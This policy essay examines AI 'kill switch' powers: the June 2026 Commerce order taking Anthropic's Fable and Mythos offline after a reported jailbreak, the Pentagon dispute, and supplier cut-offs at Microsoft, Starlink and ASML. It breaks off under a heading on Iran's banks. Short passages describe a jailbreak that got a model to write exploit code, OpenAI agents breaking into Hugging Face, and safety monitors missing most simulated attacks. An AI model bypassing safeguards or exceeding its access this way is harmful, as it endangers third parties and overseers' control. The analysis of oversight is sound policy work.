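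Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for academics and auditors, and stricter rules on officials who leave for industry. They call their suggestions preliminary, and most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules alone would do much. Strict limits on later employment could also make it harder for a regulator to recruit the experts it needs.

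Letting outsiders challenge a lenient assessment would help most where the regulator and the company agree. Several American environmental laws already let citizens sue an agency that fails to carry out a duty the law requires. Rivals would often have the expertise to spot a weak assessment, but they might also file challenges to cause delay. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2017 that the drug maker ViroPharma had made 43 filings with the FDA to delay generic versions of one of its antibiotics, though the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the filings were improper. An AI law could reduce that risk by letting the disputed model stay on the market while an independent panel reviewed the challenge, unless the panel found an urgent danger.

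## Does a government use the veto for other ends? The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Even a regulator that no company has captured can use its veto for purposes other than safety. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took two of its models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Three months earlier the Defense Department had blacklisted the company. The episode is the closest yet to a real test of an American veto over AI models. People who have studied it disagree about whether officials were fixing a security problem or punishing a company they disliked.

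### An order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide after classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

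Section 3(c) of the order stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured the voluntary approach because he thought licensing would let the biggest companies capture the regulator, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

The disclaimer limited only how officials could read section 3, and a later clause preserved every power departments already had by law. The order also created no rights a company could enforce in court. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law ten days later without breaching the order's wording, although this would have surprised anyone who had relied on the order.

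### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners who defend computer systems.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could *jailbreak* the models (bypass their safeguards), according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

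Accounts of the next day differ. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after officials begged Anthropic for hours to work with them, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Both statements could be true, since the government could have approved the release before Amazon's report and reconsidered after it.

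Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's employees. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He explained how to apply for a licence but gave no reason for requiring one. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter.

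The letter did not bar American customers, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even so, few companies would have risked prosecution by guessing which of their users were American.

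Anthropic's older models stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies whose software sent requests to Fable automatically could lose service even if all their staff were American. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and had to work out what the order meant for Europeans. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that, according to American officials and company executives, the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using them. It also quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

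### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote he could change the list "at any time" and adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

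Four days later, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

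Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, set up teams to work on "shared government priorities", and provide a significant amount of computing for government testing and research.

### Was it an export?

The 12 June letter was an is-informed letter, a type that Commerce also uses to restrict particular companies' chip sales. Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and one of the regulations lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

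Neither ground clearly covers a person typing a question into a hosted model, because the weights stay on a server and the user receives only an answer. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that lawmakers think Commerce lacks that power now, though legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that officials already claim.

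The letter's application to foreigners inside the United States relied on the rule about *deemed exports*. Under that rule, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology, without seeing it, is not a release. Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on its replies to a huge number of questions. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and that the regulations do not treat sharing that version as a deemed export.

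The country-based ground has a simpler problem, which is that the regulation names particular countries, while the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

No court settled whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore claim the same authority again without having defended it.

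### A decision without a second signature

When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application alongside Commerce. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from those departments, and that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. It is odd that one department can impose a licence requirement alone when a company needs the agreement of several to get a routine licence.

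Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked Kessler whether a call from Amazon had prompted the letter. He replied that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing office, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. That casts some doubt on Kessler's account but does not contradict it, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and Anthropic does not say when the researchers reached that view.

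Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could get the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. The president had described this framework as voluntary, but Kessler's answer suggested that his bureau could now penalize companies that did not follow it.

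### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called the change "bad news", and OpenAI described it as a short-term step while the company worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

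The delay lasted 12 days, and the government did not have to issue an order. After a government has used a veto once, a request can be enough. OpenAI had seen the government turn off a rival's models two weeks earlier, so it had reason to comply with a request it might have refused in May. It may also have agreed with the officials about the risk, and the public record does not show which consideration mattered more.

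The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the combination of letters, requests and unpublished rules a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner before an election. Nobody has reported anything like this, but ruling it out would require the criteria for choosing partners, which the administration had not released.

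Secrecy also undercuts Sacks's reason for avoiding licences. If a few companies negotiate releases privately with officials, the largest still have the best access to the regulator, and outsiders are less likely to notice favours than under a published licensing rule.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when it released Fable. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according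 to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One statute concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a system. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the designation under this statute violated it and amounted to "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge permanently barred the department from using the statute against Anthropic.

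On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malice and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. The court acknowledged that the department had skipped procedures the act requires but held the lapse harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

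The two courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge found that the department had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about how the government uses AI. The appeals court majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Since judges who had the parties' evidence disagreed about why officials acted, it is unsurprising that observers also disagree about the motive for the June order.

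On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties called the designation a "sham process" in which the decision came before the reasons. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

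### A security fix

Several facts support taking the June order at face value. The warning came from outside the government, from Amazon, which had little to gain from a shutdown because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models. Officials asked Anthropic to act before they compelled it to. Their order covered two models and left the rest of Anthropic's business alone. They restored access for the users they trusted most within two weeks, and for everyone else shortly after Anthropic had a fix. OpenAI also had to hold back a model, though it had no comparable quarrel with the administration. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

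The government's case is weakest on the size of the danger. Anthropic says it gave the same vulnerability to eight other models, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration of how to exploit it. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but outsiders with access to Amazon's report could check it. If the result is right, attackers could get almost all of the ability the order removed from other sources. Officials could reply that a hole found within three days of Fable's public release suggested there were others.

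The order was also a poor match for the flaw. It restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The letter covered Mythos too, which only vetted partners could use, although the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a possible explanation from an unnamed source, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. That would explain why the government used export law and readmitted American organisations first. But this is one person's account, and Anthropic's statements describe only the jailbreak.

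### Or leverage

People who suspect a different motive point to how officials talked about the company. An administration official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", that some colleagues had wanted to give it a chance, and that "they screwed us". These remarks suggest that Anthropic's reputation affected how officials reacted to its refusal to withdraw Fable. They also suggest that part of the administration had been trying to repair the relationship, which is evidence against a plan to punish the company.

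Anthropic was unusually exposed to pressure at the time. It had filed confidentially to go public, and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Bove notes that investors would have to consider the risk that the government could turn off the company's models at will. Lutnick's second letter reserved the power to change the terms, so that risk could weigh on Anthropic without any threat from him.

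At the end of June, Anthropic promised more than the repair of one safeguard. It also promised dedicated teams and free computing for the government, which have little to do with Amazon's report. But Anthropic says its promises built on nearly two years of joint testing, and most of them resemble what the June executive order asked of every developer. The published terms cover testing, jailbreaks and releases, not surveillance or weapons. If officials wanted the order against Anthropic to end its legal fight with the Defense Department, it failed. Anthropic continued its lawsuits and won the California case two months later.

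The public evidence fits a real security worry, handled by officials who distrusted Anthropic, better than it fits a plan to punish the company. That judgement could change if the government's assessment of the jailbreak became public and proved to be weakly supported. Even if the worry was real, officials might have given a company they viewed more favourably a phone call and another week.

### Anthropic's own position

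In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those conditions. It warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release anything. Two days before the order, Dario Amodei had proposed mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

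Anthropic's position is consistent, and it also suits the company. A statute that applied equally to every developer would bind its rivals, and a process with deadlines would have spared it an overnight shutdown. Such a law would also have let the government block Fable lawfully if the evidence had been good enough, but Anthropic presumably expected the evidence to fall short.

### Which safeguards the order had

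| Safeguard | In the June order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Absent | The regulation refers to military-intelligence users, but no public rule said what kind of jailbreak or ability would bring a model under control |
| Second approver | Absent | Several senior officials joined the calls with Anthropic, but no one outside Commerce had to agree |
| Time limit | Absent | The controls ran "until further notice" and ended when Lutnick chose |
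| Court review | Available but unused | A customer sued after 11 days and dropped the case before any ruling |
| Notice to users | Absent from the government | Anthropic told its customers the same evening, after the order had taken effect |

Court review was weaker than the table suggests. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Such cases take months, and an 18-day order will usually end before a court rules. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would create a way to appeal an order but would not set an end date for it.

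The June order shows that one cabinet secretary could take a leading AI model offline worldwide within hours, with no new law and without giving a reason. A single episode cannot show how often governments misuse this power, and a misuse might have looked much the same from outside, with a private letter, a national security claim, negotiations and a settlement. Is-informed letters are also confidential. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it and someone gave Bloomberg a copy. If a company chose to comply quietly, there would be no case to study.

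## What happens when suppliers switch customers off

Anthropic turned its models off in June because a government department told it to. Senator Kennedy wants to leave that decision with the developer. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Companies can already shut down any model they host, so his AI Emergency Button Act would roughly preserve current practice and add a legal duty to keep the switch working. The bill may not advance, because senators of both parties told the Associated Press in September that Congress would not act on AI soon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

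### Why leave the switch with the company

Since Kennedy's bill gives no official a shutdown power, no official could use one to win concessions or to favour the government's own model.

The operator can also act sooner than an agency, which under the AI Kill Switch Act might not hear of an incident for 15 days. Under a procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach, an AI monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents got into Hugging Face.

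An operator can also stop one part of a system and leave the rest running. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need.

But operators know less about their own systems than this argument suggests. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially, so the monitor may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. An agency relying on the company's reports would presumably know even less than the company does.

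The larger problem is that a company able to stop a dangerous agent can also cut off a customer, either for its own reasons or because a government has pressured it. Kennedy's proposal, as he describes it, does nothing to limit this power. Several suppliers of other technology have cut customers off, and the cases below are ones that made the news. Companies close accounts every day for fraud or unpaid bills, mostly without publicity, so these cases cannot show how often suppliers abuse the power.

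### Three customers of Microsoft

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed kill switches that let people halt AI agents in an emergency. In 2025, three customers lost access to some or all of Microsoft's ordinary services, such as email and cloud storage.

| Customer | What happened | Ground | How long it took | Reversed? | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft | Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts | European Union sanctions | Four days from the sanctions to the cut-off | Yes, after about eight days | Moved to an Indian email provider and sued in Delhi |
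| Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | He lost his Microsoft email account | American sanctions | Up to three months; the press reported it in May | No reversal announced that year | Khan moved to Proton, a Swiss provider; the court later planned to replace Microsoft's office software |
| An Israeli military intelligence unit | Microsoft disabled some of its cloud storage and AI services | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Seven weeks from a press report to the cut-off | No reversal announced that year | Reportedly moved its data out and planned to use Amazon's cloud |

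The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's account. Microsoft disputed this, saying that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in touch with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official. Both statements could be true, because Microsoft could keep the court as a customer without keeping Khan. It is unclear from the company's wording whether Microsoft or the court closed the account. Either way, the reason was an American sanctions order, which exposes American companies to penalties if they serve the people it names.

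Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara, an Indian customer, because of European sanctions. Nayara told the Delhi High Court that neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft may have worried about its large business in the EU. But it restored Nayara's accounts while it was still discussing the matter with EU officials, so the sanctions probably did not clearly require the suspension. A cautious company can apply sanctions more widely than lawmakers intended.

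Microsoft enforced its own rules against the Israeli unit only after the Guardian reported in August 2025 that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company opened a review and found evidence for parts of the report. Its president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because it had promised its customers privacy. An AI company that promises not to read its business customers' data might likewise have to learn from a journalist what a customer was doing with its model.

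The review also gave the unit time to move. Investigating before cutting off service is fairer to innocent customers, but it gives guilty ones weeks to leave.

### Starlink over Ukraine

SpaceX, the rocket company led by Elon Musk, provides internet service through Starlink, a network of more than 11,000 satellites. Ukraine's army uses Starlink to communicate and fly drones. SpaceX also supplies a military-grade version, Starshield.

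Musk's control over Starlink was already in dispute in 2022, when Ukraine wanted to use the service for a drone attack on Russia's fleet near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Keith (2026), in *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right*, reports that Musk refused a request to switch coverage on because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". But The Irish Times (2026) reports that he cut off access during the operation. The difference matters because a customer cut off during an operation may lose people and equipment, while refusing to extend coverage leaves its existing service in place.

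In February 2026 SpaceX used the same control to help Ukraine. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had given Musk evidence that Russian forces were steering long-range drones with Starlink. According to Babel, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, SpaceX drew up a list of approved Ukrainian users and blocked the Russians. Writing the software took about a day, and a source called the move a political decision by Musk. Few governments could have acted so quickly, but Ukraine now depended on Musk's goodwill.

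That summer, Ukraine asked for permission to use Starlink on drones striking inside Russia. A Ukrainian official told The Kyiv Independent that Musk's representatives said the Trump administration should decide, and the administration said SpaceX should.

Overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield terminals began without warning to lose their connection if they moved too fast, and Ukrainian troops cancelled combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The limit was about 160 kilometres per hour, too slow for the drones that intercept incoming Russian ones. A ministry source said the next day that the service was working again on the move, but the disruption lasted until 24 October, according to Cirrone (2026), *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations*.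 PBS News' *Starlink* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky indicated that the disruption had contributed to civilian deaths.

Nobody has established who ordered the slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that appears in Hindustan Times as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, attributes the order to Musk, who, like Trump, was angry about Ukrainian attacks on Russian diesel refineries. Some officials told the newspaper that Musk had acted alone, while another source said he had spoken to Trump beforehand. During the uproar, SpaceX's representatives reportedly called the White House to agree on a message that the two had coordinated. Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military*. All these accounts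 rely on unnamed sources, several of whom had reason to blame someone else.

Public statements about the limits conflicted. Musk said on 14 October that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits. Trump denied responsibility two days later. On 24 October Musk said Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive strikes, and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole", though he still attributed the Starshield limits to the government. The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026) also gives Kyiv's answer, from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky. He said that commercial terminals in Ukraine could not work above 70 to 90 kilometres per hour, or at all over Russia, so the army could not have used them for such strikes. Speed settings and service records could probably show who was right, but no independent body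 was responsible for checking them.

The technology makes it harder to separate the company's decisions from the government's. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* explains that Starshield has only hundreds of satellites of its own and passes much of its data through Starlink's network. A government that owns such a system can therefore still depend on the company whose network carries its data.

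New disruptions followed in November. SpaceX said it had changed nothing, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины*. Later that month Zelensky said that service was normal in territory Ukraine held, but that limits over occupied land stopped his forces from intercepting drones before they reached Ukrainian-held areas. He still did not know who had made the political decision. "We ask one side, they say it's the other," he said, according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield*.

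### A machine that needs its maker

ASML, whose EUV machines are used to make advanced AI chips, may also be able to switch customers off. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that it had reassured Dutch officials that it could. There is no public record of ASML using this ability, and nobody has said publicly whether it would act on its own judgement or wait for a government's instruction.

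According to the same report, the machines need such frequent maintenance that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. A supplier whose customers are this dependent hardly needs a kill switch, because it can stop sending engineers. A law meant to limit suppliers' power would therefore have to cover maintenance and updates as well as kill switches.

### Companies still answer to governments

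Microsoft applied its own rules when it acted against the Israeli unit, as did SpaceX when it refused coverage near Sevastopol. Khan lost his account because of a government's sanctions. Nayara's cut-off falls between these cases, since Microsoft apparently went further than the law clearly required. The October slowdown could have been a company's decision, a government's or a joint one.

These cases suggest that giving the switch to companies would not keep it away from "any government", as Kennedy hopes it would. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that a handful of AI companies could withdraw access from whole countries, and that their home governments could force them to. Keith recounts a February 2025 Reuters report that an American envoy, Keith Kellogg, had warned Zelensky that Ukraine might lose Starlink if it did not sign a deal on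 critical minerals. Musk called the report false, but if it was accurate, a government was using a company's switch to threaten another country.

Foreign governments can apply pressure too. Officials and lawmakers in Taiwan worry that Starlink might be unavailable in a war with China, because Musk's car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai. The same concern would apply to an AI developer with valuable business in a country that wanted one of the developer's customers cut off.

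Even so, the company's power to switch customers off is not equivalent to the government's. An official who pressures a company in private needs its cooperation, and the company can refuse, go public or sue, as Anthropic did over its Defense Department blacklisting. A statutory order would be harder to resist but would name the official responsible. In October, Ukraine had neither protection, because its supplier did not resist publicly and no official would admit to giving the order.

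### What the customer could do

Nayara had the best recourse because it could sue in its own country, where Microsoft had customers and staff. Microsoft restored the accounts soon after the lawsuit became public, but the lawsuit may not have been the reason, since Microsoft was also talking to the EU. Khan's problem was the American sanctions, which a case against Microsoft would not have removed.

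Ukraine relied on diplomacy and publicity. Raufoglu's *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe* reports that the country's senior diplomat in Washington was still waiting for an explanation from the Pentagon and SpaceX a week after the slowdown began. Two Democratic senators then gave SpaceX until 30 November to explain who had authorised the limits. Representative Jim Himes, who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, warned that it could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control", according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). These are serious threats to a company with large government contracts, but they come from American politicians, and Ukraine has no vote in Congress. A private company in Ukraine's position would have had even less influence.

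The customers' next steps depended on how easily they could replace the service. Khan and Nayara could get email elsewhere, and the Israeli unit could rent storage from another cloud company. Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is working on satellites, but nobody can match Starlink soon. Amazon is still deploying a rival network, and Keith reports that several competing satellite companies have heard that SpaceX's rockets are booked until 2028 or 2029. Customers of AI models are probably closer to Nayara's position as long as several developers offer similar models. One security executive told ITPro that the risk is greater for small businesses, which are more likely to have built their work around a single model.

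Some of SpaceX's critics, including the former labor secretary Robert Reich, want the government to own it, so that officials responsible for foreign policy would decide who loses service. But state ownership would let the same government that Ukraine suspected of ordering the slowdown control service. Jonathan Last, a conservative critic of SpaceX's power, considers breaking up the company or regulating it more strictly instead. Congress could also require stronger contracts for military communications. These might set a notice period, name who can approve a restriction and send disputes to an arbitrator.

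Such terms would suit AI services too, with an exception for emergencies. These suppliers were withdrawing a working service from a customer or refusing to extend it, not stopping a machine that had gone out of control. A developer should not have to give notice before it stops an agent that is breaking into another company's computers, but it can usually wait a few weeks and give its reasons before it drops a hospital or a foreign ministry. Kennedy's bill could leave emergency stops to the company and still require notice and an appeal for other cut-offs. A company could then try to avoid appeals by calling every cut-off an emergency, so an outside reviewer would have to check that claim after each emergency cut-off.

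## What financial sanctions teach about chokepoints

Karim Khan's email account closed because American sanctions bind the companies that serve sanctioned people. Governments have used this kind of power longest in banking. The United States has been reading other countries' payment messages since 2001, and in 2012 it helped get Iran's main banks removed from the network that carries them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew on this record to build a general theory of *weaponized interdependence*, in which states use their control of network hubs to spy on others or cut them off.

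### How networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that globalisation concentrates power in a few hubs. Many scholars had expected it to spread power around. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but thought such imbalances would shrink as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reason that new members of a network tend to join whichever intermediary already has the most connections, because a service is worth more when more people use it. Busy intermediaries also learn faster than small ones. Early leads therefore grow until a few hubs carry most of the traffic, without anyone planning it. A rival with a better service then has to persuade many users to move together, since hardly anyone gains by moving alone.

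The hubs of finance and the internet grew up mostly in the United States and allied countries, which led innovation when those networks were forming. A state with authority over a hub can gain two powers. The *panopticon effect* is the ability to collect information from whatever passes through the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to limit or punish others' use of the hub.

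To use either power, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub as well as suitable laws and agencies. After September 2001, American intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of data from the internet companies and cables on American soil. But the government had few legal tools for making those companies cut foreigners off, and successive administrations had promised to leave online commerce alone. Such limits may not last. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models overnight.

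The theory applies less well to oil, which has too many sellers for anyone to control the trade from a single point, and to countries with few foreign connections, which have less to lose. Farrell and Newman also write mainly about states, while Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which any "actor" can exploit its position in a network, which would cover SpaceX's control of Starlink.

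### What SWIFT and dollar clearing do

When a Brazilian importer pays an Indian supplier in dollars, the importer's bank sends the instruction over SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries messages but holds no money. The dollars then move between accounts at large New York banks, known as *correspondent banks*, which settle with each other through American systems in a step called *dollar clearing*. Neither company is American, but the payment passes through banks that must obey American sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion in penalties for moving dollars on behalf of customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

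Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar. A bank that lost access to dollar clearing could do little international business, so the threat of losing it works even on banks with no American branch. *Secondary sanctions* use this threat against foreigners who deal with a sanctioned target.

European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly to avoid depending on another bank's chokepoint, a messaging system that the bank now called Citibank was developing. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

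On paper, nobody controls SWIFT alone. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, and the roughly 2,400 financial institutions that own it elect its 25 directors, according to its website. Since 1997 the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, have formally overseen it together (Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*). The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight, and the Federal Reserve takes part.

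### Reading the messages

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data to trace terrorists' money. The subpoenas were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, and SWIFT complied in secret.

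The *New York Times* revealed the programme on 23 June 2006. Three days later the National Bank of Belgium, SWIFT's lead overseer, published a clarification, *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006), which described the central banks' shared interest as financial stability. Their job was to keep the network safe and reliable, not to protect its users from a government that wanted to read their messages. European politicians objected to the programme on privacy grounds, but Farrell and Newman find that the dominant coalition in the EU quietly approved of it, provided the Americans shared what they learned.

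### Iran's banks, removed twice

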